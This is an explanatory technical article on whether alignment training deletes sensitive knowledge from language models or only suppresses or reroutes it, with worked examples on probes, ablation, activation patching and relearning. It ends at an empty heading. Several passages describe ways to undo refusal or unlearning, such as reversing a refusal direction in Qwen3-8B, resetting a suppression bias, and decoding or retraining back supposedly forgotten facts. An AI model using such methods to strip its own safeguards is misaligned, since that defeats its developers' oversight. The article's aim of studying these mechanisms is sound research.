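# Does alignment training remove sensitive concepts from a language model or change when they affect its output?

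## The question and four competing accounts

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, they fit the network to an enormous body of text, from which it learns grammar, facts and a good deal of material they don't want it to repeat. In post-training, they turn this text predictor into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Post-training also makes the assistant refuse some requests, discuss some subjects more mildly and steer away from others, and researchers disagree about what that part of the training does inside the network.

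Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, 32 politically sensitive questions in English. The model gave detailed, historically accurate answers to all of them, including pointed questions about Tiananmen Square. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The model must contain the facts, since it gives them in English, but this case doesn't establish what alignment training changed. Chinese text on the web is already censored, so pretraining may account for part of the gap, and an English prompt may reach the facts more easily than a Chinese one.

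### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

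$$h' = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Apart from a rescaling step, the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything earlier components have added. Because these contributions are summed, researchers can examine what one component contributed and what happens without it.

The two terms do different jobs. Attention heads, of which each layer has several, carry information between positions, for instance from the word "Tiananmen" to the last token before the answer. MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) work on one position at a time. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, break an MLP block into pairs of vectors, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$:

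$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The dot product measures how well the stream $x$ matches the key. The function $\sigma$ preserves a good match and reduces a bad one to roughly zero. The result scales the value vector, which the block then adds to the stream, making particular words more likely. GPT2-medium, the small model that Lee and colleagues studied, has 4,096 key-value pairs in each of its 24 layers. The set of streams that activate a key is that key's activation region. A value vector can therefore remain unchanged in the weights but contribute almost nothing while the stream is outside its key's activation region.

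Concepts often correspond to directions in this space. To find one for "harmful request", researchers run the model on harmful and harmless prompts, average the activity over each set, subtract one average from the other and scale the difference to length one. Call the result $\hat v$. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on the activity to see what it can read there, and $h \cdot \hat v$ already makes a crude one. Ablation takes the direction out:

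$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the activity along $\hat v$. Any larger $\alpha$ reverses that activity, which is steering (pushing activity along a direction) rather than removal. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusal may be only one of several structures that represent refusal.

### What "removed" can mean

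Someone who says that training removed a concept may mean any of four things.

The strictest account is that alignment training removes the knowledge from the weights. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines removal in terms of a training set $D$ and a part of it, $F$, that the model should forget. Removal succeeds if the resulting model is, at least approximately, indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on $D$ without $F$. Such a model may still guess some answers about $F$ correctly, because other data support the guess.

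A weaker claim is that nobody can read the concept from the model's activations. Whether this is true always depends on the probe and prompts used. A linear probe can miss what a more flexible one finds, and the weights may hold a fact that none of the tested prompts activate.

A still weaker possibility is that later layers no longer use the information, even though a probe can still find it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a way to test whether a model uses a property by deleting it from the model's activity and checking whether the predictions change. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) applied this test to singular and plural to find out whether the model relies on the encodings that probes find. The deletion is imperfect because *Amnesic Probing* removes only what linear classifiers can detect, and its discussion advises caution about causal conclusions for that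 reason.

Last, the concept may just not appear in the output. That is all a user can see, and all that GLM-Z1's Chinese refusals establish.

Knowledge that is absent from the weights can't appear in the model's activity unless the prompt supplies it. If the activity carries no trace of a concept, later layers have nothing to use, and information that no layer uses won't affect the answer. None of these implications holds in reverse. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, places the possibilities on a scale from behavioural suppression, through weakened representations, to true forgetting, and describes true forgetting in large models as an open challenge.

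A second ambiguity is what "the concept" covers. It could mean recognising that a prompt concerns Tiananmen, knowing that the army moved against protesters in 1989, or being able to write an accurate account of it. A model can easily have one of these abilities without the others. A developer might well want a model that has lost the facts needed to culture a dangerous pathogen but still recognises the request as dangerous. In that case, evidence that the topic can be read from the model's internal activity would not show whether the model still knows how to culture the pathogen.

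Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, say that a model has a capability if, for every input in a stated domain, a linear readout from one of its layers gives the correct result. This definition, which they present as an idealisation, does not refer to the model's output. It works well for counting letters in a string, where the result is a single number, but it is much less clear how to apply it to a ten-step protocol, which the model has to compose over hundreds of tokens.

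### Four accounts

On the **removal** account, training deletes a concept's representation or the knowledge behind it. In 2023, Jain and colleagues listed three things fine-tuning might do: delete an old capability, minimally transform it, or amplify a different one. Their experiments favoured minimal transformation. Hardly anyone now describes ordinary refusal training as deletion. Deletion is now mainly a goal of unlearning research, which tries to make a model lose specific knowledge.

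Yoon and colleagues complain that even "unlearning" covers a lot of work with aims other than removal: lowering the probability of certain answers, scrambling the model's activity on certain prompts, overwriting a fact, or teaching the model to say it doesn't know. A test that counts only missing answers will reward a blanket refusal, although a model that had never seen the data would have no reason to refuse. Methods that do aim at removal often fail. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, examined 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers and could restore most of the supposedly lost information by intervening on intermediate layers. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports a similar failure in language models and proposes a training method that better resisted attempts to retrain the knowledge back in.

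In the **bypass** account, training leaves a capability intact but makes small changes elsewhere that keep it from activating. Lee and colleagues concluded that preference training against toxic language left the toxic capabilities "not removed, but rather bypassed", in their case through a learned offset in the residual stream. Jain and colleagues describe something similar, a wrapper, which is a thin transformation on top of an intact capability.

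Frank's **routing** account splits the process into three stages: detecting a concept, routing from that concept to a kind of response, and producing the output. It holds that post-training leaves detection and knowledge alone and installs or changes the route. A bypass offset could shift every prompt alike without detecting the topic, but a route requires the network to detect the topic, which then determines whether the model answers, refuses or reframes. GLM-Z1 fits this account if the route depends on language as well as topic. Routing is a less specific claim about mechanism than bypass. Frank infers it from the effects of interventions, does not locate it in any particular component, and grants that other internal arrangements could produce the same observations.

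**Reshaping.** Training may instead alter the representations themselves, partly or gradually. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) develop this account most fully in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained a small transformer on English and French, then on English alone. It stopped producing French well before step 100 of the English-only training, but its internal ability to tell coherent French from shuffled French began to fail only later. When they reintroduced French before this ability began to fail, the model recovered the language immediately; after that point, it relearned French much less readily. In companion experiments on an artificial grammar, they traced the slow loss to random noise that accumulates in the weight updates, with no pressure aimed at the forgotten material.

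*SafeEvo* (2026) offers more limited support. It tracks the set of components that produce refusal in Llama-3-8B during safety training. After several training steps, the set's similarity to the one in the pretrained model had fallen to about 0.60, where 1 would mean the sets were identical. But the refusal mechanism would also be expected to change under the routing account, and this result doesn't show that the representation of harm itself changed.

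Removal excludes the other three accounts for any one piece of knowledge, because the weights either still hold it or they don't. Bypass, routing and reshaping can all be true of one model. Luo and colleagues suggest that models with recoverable knowledge are between their two timescales, when behaviour has already changed but representations are still largely intact. Bypass or routing would then describe early training, and reshaping would describe late training.

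Different accounts can also fit different parts of the same model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked the open model OLMo-3 through its training. The model's representation of moral content formed in pretraining, rotated by about 40 degrees during supervised fine-tuning and then remained stable. The direction behind refusal was mostly new, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest forerunner in the pretrained model (1 would mean the same direction, 0 an unrelated one). Training therefore mildly reshaped the moral representation but created a mostly new route for refusal. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found a similar mixture. Post-training barely changed where models store facts, and the old representations of those facts still worked afterwards, but new ones had developed alongside them.

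The table sets out what each account predicts in its pure form.

| Measurement | Removal | Bypass | Routing | Reshaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight changes | Enough to destroy what the weights stored | Small, either spread out or confined to a wrapper | Concentrated on links from detection to response | Distance from the pretrained weights grows with training |
| Probe accuracy | Chance, even for flexible probes | Close to the pretrained level | Close to the pretrained level | Falls partly or late; an old probe may fail where a new one works |
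| Ablation | Ablating the concept recovers nothing | Taking out the offset or wrapper restores the behaviour | Cutting the link restores the answer; so does ablating the detected concept, if the facts lie elsewhere | Recovery is partial and weakens as training continues |
| Relearning speed | No faster than for a model that never had the knowledge | Fast, and reaches beyond the retraining examples | Fast, and reaches beyond the retraining examples | Fast early in post-training, slow later |
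| Comparison with the pretrained model | The stored knowledge is missing | Same machinery, different activity reaching it | Same concept directions, new link to refusal | Concept directions rotated, weakened or partly replaced |

Fast relearning is good evidence against removal, but it doesn't help distinguish bypass from routing. Distinguishing them requires intervening on the detected concept itself.

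### A network of two numbers

A very small example shows how different internal changes can produce the same silence. Let a network's entire internal state be two numbers, $t$ and $p$. The number $t$ is 1 when a prompt concerns a forbidden topic and 0 otherwise; $p$ does the same for a permitted topic. A prompt may concern both or neither. Two outputs report what the network has to say on each:

$$y_t = \max(0,\; 2t - 1), \qquad y_p = \max(0,\; 2p - 1)$$

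Before post-training, $y_t = 1$ for prompts on the forbidden topic and $y_t = 0$ for all others. At least three kinds of change could suppress $y_t$ without altering $y_p$.

- *Erase the code.* The network now writes $t = 0$ whatever the prompt, so $y_t = \max(0, -1) = 0$.
- *Ignore it at the readout.* The value of $t$ is still 1 or 0, but its weight in the output falls from 2 to 0. Again $y_t = \max(0, -1) = 0$.
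- *Add an offset.* An earlier step subtracts 0.6 from $t$ on every prompt. A forbidden prompt now gives $t = 0.4$, and $2 \times 0.4 - 1 = -0.2$, just short of the threshold. The output is 0.

No user could tell these networks apart. In each pair of numbers in the next table, the first is for a forbidden prompt and the second is for any other prompt.

| Change | Value of $t$ | Probe on $t$ | $y_t$ after setting $t$ to 0 | $y_t$ after adding 0.6 to $t$ | $y_t$ with the pretrained $t$ put back |
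|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | 0 / 0 | Chance | 0 / 0 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 1 / 0 |
| Ignored | 1 / 0 | Perfect | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Offset | 0.4 / −0.6 | Perfect | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

The probe identifies the erased network. Restoring the pretrained value of $t$, a form of activation interchange, identifies the network with the dead readout, because good information now reaches the readout and still has no effect. Together, the two tests distinguish all three cases. Adding 0.6 can mislead, because it can increase output without recovering knowledge. It restores the offset network exactly, but it also makes the erased network respond with 0.2 to every prompt, including those on gardening.

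Another weakness of the offset network is that raising its readout weight from 2 to 5 makes a forbidden prompt give $5 \times 0.4 - 1 = 1$, while other prompts still give 0. This is a toy version of how Lee and colleagues undid their model's training, by enlarging a key's activation region.

We learn nothing here from ablating $t$, which means setting it to 0. Ablation becomes informative when activity along a direction causes the network to withhold an answer. Suppose a third number $f$ is 1 when the network has the relevant facts, and the answer is $\max(0,\; 2f - 1 - 2t)$. Now $t$ is a flag that suppresses the answer. When $f = 1$ and $t = 1$, the sum is −1 and the output is 0. In this simple example of routing, ablating $t$ restores the answer to full strength, but only because the flag and the facts are stored in different numbers. If one number carried both, ablation would destroy the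 facts along with the flag.

In *Hidden, not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied a trained version of this problem. They trained a network to compress 16 input features into four internal numbers and reconstruct the inputs from them, then trained it to suppress one target feature in its output. In 100 networks, they froze the first stage, which computes the internal numbers, and trained only the readout to suppress the target. They measured recovery as the probability that an input containing the target gets a higher output than one without it, so 0.5 is chance level. After suppression, the score was 0.505. Resetting a single bias, the analogue of the −1 above, to its value before suppression raised the score to 0.815. Another patch, which took the absolute value of the suppressed signal, also produced plenty of output but scored 0.159 because it responded to a different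 feature that shared the target's axis.

Freezing the first stage guarantees that the representation survives, so those results can't show that training tends to preserve it. When Samanta and colleagues trained the first stage too, the bias trick stopped working (0.501) and a linear probe's score dropped from 0.867 to 0.511. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still scored 0.722, although most people would count the linear probe's result as deletion. The tree-based probe fell to chance only when they added a little noise to the internal numbers.

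They also trained on only the other 15 outputs, leaving out the target's own. The target's contribution to the internal numbers still shrank, from 0.2 to 0.0025, because it interfered with features the network had to reconstruct. A representation can evidently wear away without any training aimed at it, through interference, as here, or through accumulated noise, as in the experiments of Luo and colleagues. Samanta and colleagues leave open whether large language models lose concepts in the same way.

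## What probes, ablation and retraining can show

Samanta and colleagues had chosen the 16 features in their small network, so they could tell when a probe had missed one. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a full-sized language model. Researchers have to infer them by reading the model's activity, altering that activity while the model runs, or training the model further. All three methods can give misleading results, and probes do so most easily because it takes very little for a probe to score perfectly.

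### What a probe's accuracy is worth

Most probes in this field are linear. A researcher runs the model on $n$ prompts, records the residual stream at the last token in one layer, and stacks the resulting vectors into a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. A vector $y$ holds the labels, say +1 for a sensitive prompt and −1 for a control. Frank fits the probe with ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

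$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The probe classifies a new prompt by the sign of $h \cdot w$, where $h$ is the activity on that prompt. $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and Frank sets it to 1.

Frank's main set has 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive, and the vectors in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B have 4,096 entries. Getting every training prompt right therefore puts 48 conditions on 4,096 adjustable weights. Unless one prompt's vector happens to be a combination of the others, some $w$ satisfies $Xw = y$ exactly, whatever the labels are. They could come from coin tosses. The penalty barely interferes. If $K = XX^\top$ is the table of dot products between prompts, the probe's outputs on its own training prompts are

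$$Xw = K(K + \lambda I)^{-1} y$$

If $K$ multiplies a pattern of labels by $\kappa$, the probe reproduces a fraction $\kappa/(\kappa+\lambda)$ of that pattern, which is 99% when $\kappa = 99$ and $\lambda = 1$.

Frank's controls show that a probe can score 100% on its training prompts even when the model has no internal category matching the labels. Probes for political content scored 100% on their training prompts at every layer tested, in all nine models. Probes for food versus technology, science versus history, and geography versus music did the same in Qwen3-8B, with only eight prompts on each side. Frank then shuffled the political labels at random 200 times, and the probes on Qwen3-8B still scored 100% from layer 3 onwards.

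Testing probes on prompts kept out of training gives a more useful score. When Frank trained on five sixths of the prompts and tested on the rest, in rotation, accuracy with shuffled labels fell to about 50%, or chance, while accuracy with the true labels was between 73% and 100% across eight models. A stricter test holds out a whole topic, for instance by training on Tibet, Xinjiang and three others and testing on Tiananmen. Frank's probes mostly pass this too, which suggests that they found something broader than a list of place names. But the test sets are tiny. Hong Kong and COVID each have one sensitive prompt and one control, so the score on either topic can only be 0, 50 or 100%. And since every topic concerns the Chinese state, a probe that detected China rather than political sensitivity might do about as well.

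More data doesn't remove the difficulty, because a probe can also learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on almost 40,000 sentences to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. As a control, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. ELMo can't have encoded these random tags, so a probe can only get them right by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

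A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its extra tenth of a point of accuracy is very weak evidence about ELMo, given how much the network could memorise. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by a tenth of a point. The control can also reverse a conclusion about which layer is better, since ELMo's first layer scored 0.6 points higher than its second on accuracy but 5.4 points lower on selectivity.

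Barez and colleagues still recommend the comparison, although the original design has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, a 2020 paper on probe design, points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best possible probe for such a task simply memorises each word's tag, so the task hardly resembles language. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is unclear how to apply them to whole sentences. This is a problem here because harmfulness is a property of a whole request. For example, "how do I kill a Python process" is harmless even though it contains the word "kill".

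Researchers can design a control for the particular shortcut that a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a piece of activity from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers copy it into another run. Activity from early in the reasoning succeeds more often, so a probe might score well by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among pieces of activity at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between activity and success. The real probes score higher than this control by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers could use a similar control for a probe that detects sensitive requests, by shuffling labels among prompts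 that share a subject.

Another baseline is a copy of the network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the same analysis on such copies and accepting a finding only if it is stronger than their results. This matters because, as Belinkov reports, probes can extract a good deal of information even from a randomised network. To measure the effects of post-training, though, the most informative baseline is the pretrained model. A probe score of 95% after post-training means little without the pretrained model's score from the same procedure.

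### Information that the model does not use

Even if a probe passes all these tests, the model may not use the information the probe detects. *Amnesic Probing* gives an example from BERT, a model that fills in missing words. A linear probe was right 85% of the time about whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers deleted the directions the probe had found, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe beat guessing. Deleting the 36 directions this required barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%.

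Removing broad parts of speech meant deleting 264 directions, which lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so most of the drop came from losing parts of speech in particular. For grammatical dependencies, deleting 738 directions lowered accuracy to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random ones lowered it to 12.3%, so most of that drop can't be attributed to losing dependencies in particular. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion (0.085).

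Phrase boundaries may well matter in BERT before the layer in question. Calling a concept "unused" always means that it is unused from a particular layer onwards, on a particular set of prompts.

### Recognition and knowledge

A model that refuses selectively must recognise what it refuses. Suppose it declines a question about Tiananmen and answers a matching one about the Kent State shootings. Its output depends on the prompt only through its internal activity, so if a function $g$ turns activity into output, then

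$$g(h_1) \neq g(h_2) \quad \text{requires} \quad h_1 \neq h_2.$$

A model's internal activity must differ somewhere between the questions it refuses and those it answers, whatever post-training did to the facts. Even a model that had lost all information about 1989 would still need to detect the subject in order to decline it, and the word "Tiananmen" in the prompt makes that easy.

Every account of selective refusal, including removal, therefore predicts that the model can still detect sensitive prompts. Removal predicts low scores only for probes that test for the missing facts. A probe that separates sensitive from ordinary prompts doesn't test whether the model retains those facts, so even high accuracy on held-out topics isn't evidence for routing over removal.

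To test whether knowledge survives unlearning, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained a small decoder at each layer of models that had undergone it. The decoder learned to produce answers from the model's activity on some of the supposedly forgotten questions, and the researchers then tested it on the others. One question asked in what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John. After one unlearning method, the model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 still produced the correct answer, 2005. This is a single example chosen by the researchers, but the decoders recovered substantial material across three benchmarks, including from a model in which linear probes had appeared to find none.

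They also prove that silence in the output need not mean absence inside. The last step of a language model turns the final activity $R$ into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, as $WR + b$. It then converts the scores into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 7 and 6. If moving $R$ along some direction $v$ raises all scores equally, whatever the model stores along $v$ is invisible in its output. Let $S$ be the sensitive content, $\mu_S$ the average activity along $v$ for each value of $S$, and $\varepsilon$ the amount by which $v$ falls short of this perfect invisibility. Then the information about $S$ in the output $Z$, given the context $C$, obeys

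$$I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

while the information in the activity obeys

$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac12 \log\!\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

where $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely $\mu_S$ spreads and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise along $v$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the output contains nothing about $S$, and the activity can contain any amount. The theorem assumes well-behaved (Gaussian) noise, and it shows only that such an arrangement is possible. Whether a given training method produces one is a question for experiments.

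A trained decoder learns from questions in the same collection as those it is tested on, so it might pick up patterns that help it on the test questions. Comparing its results with those of the same decoder on a model that never saw the collection would show whether it does.

### Removing a direction and reversing it

In the ablation formula, $h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v$, the strength $\alpha$ determines whether activity along $v$ is removed or reversed. If $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, then $h \cdot v = 3$.

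| Strength $\alpha$ | Result $h'$ | Effect on the activity along $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 4) | Removed |
| 2 | (−3, 4) | Reversed at the same size |
| 8 | (−21, 4) | Reversed and multiplied by seven |

The part along $v$ always ends up at $1-\alpha$ times its old value.

Frank tried strengths of 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20 on Qwen3-8B, all of which reverse the model's activity along the direction instead of just removing it. Most refusals persisted at 2, none remained at 8, and the text began to lose coherence at 20. So the direction can control refusal, but a model may stop refusing when its activity is pushed seven times as far the other way, as at strength 8, even if deleting that activity would have changed nothing. Frank (2026) makes this distinction in *How Alignment Routes*, a follow-up study of the components behind refusal, describing a test at strength 5 as a directional intervention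 rather than an exact projection.

Even $\alpha = 1$ is not necessarily neutral, because it sets the value along $v$ to zero, which may be unusual. Suppose harmless prompts average 2 along $v$ and a sensitive prompt sits at 3. Setting the sensitive prompt to 0 doubles its distance from the harmless average, from 1 to 2. A strength of one third would bring it to that average. Many researchers avoid the problem by replacing a component's activity with its activity on other prompts instead of with zero.

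The direction itself may also contain more than its label suggests. A difference between two averages includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts. Suppose one axis of a model's activity holds a flag for "censor this" and another holds the facts, and both are 1 on a sensitive prompt. If the measured direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $h \cdot v = 1.4$, and exact removal gives

$$(1, 1) - 1.4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, -0.12).$$

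The model has nearly lost both the flag and the facts. Someone who saw only its output would find that it no longer refuses but can't give the answer, and might conclude that it never had the knowledge. Frank suspects something similar in Qwen3-8B, which wrote about Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen after the intervention.

Small prompt sets also make such directions unreliable. With eight pairs of prompts, Frank's directions for political content and for harmful requests appeared closely aligned in the model Yi-1.5-9B, with a cosine similarity of 0.83. The similarity fell to 0.06 when the harmful-request direction came from 120 pairs.

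### Swapping activity between prompts

Activation interchange replaces a component's output with the output it produces on another prompt. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the method with landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's output, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored output in place of that component's own. If the model now continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps to recall where landmarks are.

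For refusal, Frank runs the swap both ways between a sensitive prompt $s$ and a matched control $c$. The measure is $\ell$, which is high when the model finds a given text unlikely (technically, the average negative log-likelihood per token). The text is the model's own short answer to the control prompt. Write $\ell(s; k \leftarrow c)$ for the value on the sensitive prompt when component $k$ has its activity from the control. Then

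$$\text{necessity} = \ell(s) - \ell(s; k \leftarrow c), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \ell(c; k \leftarrow s) - \ell(c).$$

Frank divides necessity and sufficiency by the original gap, $\ell(s) - \ell(c)$. Suppose $\ell(s) = 5$ in the sensitive run and $\ell(c) = 2$ in the control run, a gap of 3. If putting the control activity into the sensitive run lowers 5 to 4.4, necessity is 0.6, or 20% of the gap. If putting the sensitive activity into the control run raises 2 to 2.3, sufficiency is 0.3, or 10%. A component with both is a candidate for triggering the refusal, while one with only necessity more likely strengthens a signal that started elsewhere.

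These words are stronger than the measurements justify. A component called "necessary" here may account for one or two per cent of the gap, and the model may still refuse without it. The text also answers the control question, so a swap could make that text more likely by carrying over information about the subject, without affecting the decision to refuse.

A cheaper method, output attribution, requires no intervention. Because the residual stream is a sum, the scores for the next token split (apart from a rescaling step) into a share from each component. To find a component's share in refusing, Frank takes the dot product of what it adds to the stream with

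$$d = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} u_r - u_a$$

where $u_r$ is the output vector for a refusal word $r$ in a fixed set $R$, and $u_a$ is the one for the first meaningful word of an ordinary answer. A positive result means that the component pushes directly towards refusal. A component that works by switching on later ones can have a share near zero. The attention head that Frank identifies as a likely trigger in Qwen3-8B contributes less than 1% by this measure.

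### Backup components and dormant pathways

Attribution and ablation often give different results, partly because models compensate for damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, gave a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model 1,209 factual prompts and disabled its layers one at a time. When they disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the correct answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. When the disabled attention layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the score it had contributed.

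In McGrath and colleagues' toy version, ablation doesn't reduce the output at all. Let the output be $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$, and the backup $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise. For $u = 5$, the intact network gives $5 + 0$, and setting $x$ to 0 gives $0 + 5$. Attribution correctly assigns the intact network's whole output to $x$, and ablation correctly shows that removing $x$ leaves the output unchanged. A similar backup could keep a model refusing after someone disables the pathway that normally produces the refusal. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a weak ablation effect as a sign that a component is unimportant.

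Interventions can also err the other way, by making an idle part of the network do the work. Makelov and colleagues built a network with three internal numbers that copies its input to its output:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The output does not depend on $h_1$. It would respond to $h_2$, but $h_2$ is always 0 when the network runs normally, so only $h_3$ carries the signal. Suppose we run the network on $x = 1$, which gives $h = (1, 0, 1)$, and patch in activity from $x = 5$, which is $(5, 0, 5)$, but only along $v = (1/\sqrt2,\, 1/\sqrt2,\, 0)$. The two runs differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along $v$, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$ and produces $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the patch had replaced the stored input, even though $h_3$ is still 1. The patch changes the output because the difference in $h_1$, which the network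 never uses, makes $h_2$ nonzero.

They found a real case in GPT-2 Small. In their task, the model must complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone. The correct completion is "Mary". Patching a single direction inside one MLP block cut the model's preference for "Mary" by 46.7%, while patching the entire block increased it by 8%. When they kept only the part of the direction that can affect the rest of the network, the effect shrank to 13.5%. The same check reduced the effect of a direction in the residual stream only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

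Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as ordinary facts about distributed representations. They apply the check to $h_3$ in the toy network, which everyone accepts as the true carrier. Keeping only the readable part of that direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so a sound explanation fails the check. But the output is 1.8 only if the shortened direction is left at its reduced length. Rescaled to length one, as patching along a direction requires, it gives 5 again, and so does the misleading direction when treated the same way. The check can't distinguish the two in this network because a single output leaves only one readable direction.

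Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about GPT-2. The patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this job, so one that shifts the odds by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer. A direction that has a large effect while its whole block has none still needs an explanation.

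More generally, interventions produce activity that the model would never produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric argument for this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural activity fills a disc of radius $r$, the points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, $1.41r$ from the centre. The researchers also tested three common techniques, including patching along a difference of averages, and all three moved activity away from its natural distribution.

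Such a departure is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can mislead badly if it activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what the experiment is used to claim. In the worked example, strength 8 changed a coordinate from its normal value of 3 to −21. An experiment like that can show what a model can do under intervention, but it is weak evidence about how the model normally decides.

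Dormant pathways are less of a problem when the question is whether knowledge survived. Pushing a model's activations along one fixed direction can't supply the date of a massacre or the name of a general, so if those details appear in its answer and weren't in the prompt, the model already had them. It is still unclear whether the intervention undid the mechanism that post-training installed or bypassed it.

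### Retraining and the control it needs

The relearning test changes the model's weights. Suppose a model is supposed to have forgotten 200 facts. A researcher briefly retrains it on 100 of them, then asks it four-option questions about the other 100. If its score on those questions rises from 25%, which is chance, to 70%, the retraining seems to have restored knowledge of facts it didn't cover.

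Part of the rise may not come from memory. Retraining can teach the model the format of the questions, and some facts about a person or virus can make other facts about the same subject easier to guess. The test therefore needs a second model that had never seen any of the 200 facts before it received the same retraining. If that model reaches 40%, only the first model's 30-point lead indicates knowledge that survived.

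Unlearning research outside language models already uses this control. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026) studies systems that estimate from video how engaged a person is. To test whether a system has forgotten certain people, the researchers train another from scratch without those people's clips and measure how closely the two agree. Poor performance on those people would be a bad measure of forgetting, because a crude update can ruin the predictions about them without making the system resemble one that was never trained on their clips.

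*UNO* (2025) tests relearning in image generators, using a model trained without the forgotten category as the control. After 50 updates on that category, every unlearned model of celebrity faces had recovered more than the control. With handwritten digits, the unlearned models all recovered less. A model that had lost only the data should relearn at the same speed as one that never had it, so slower relearning suggests that the unlearning training built in some resistance. This resistance is different from never having learned the category, and further training might weaken it.

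The *UNO* experiments left out the control for their largest image dataset because training another model from scratch would have cost too much, and for a large language model the cost is far higher. One substitute is to train a model on invented facts and then make it forget them, since a copy never trained on those facts can serve as the control. But facts learned in brief extra training may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, so *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) compares the two cases. For knowledge from pretraining, its attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy after every unlearning method tested.

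A simpler test for ordinary refusal training is to retrain the model only to answer harmless questions. If it then gives correct details about a subject it used to refuse to discuss, those details can't have come from the retraining data.

### Why success and failure carry different weight

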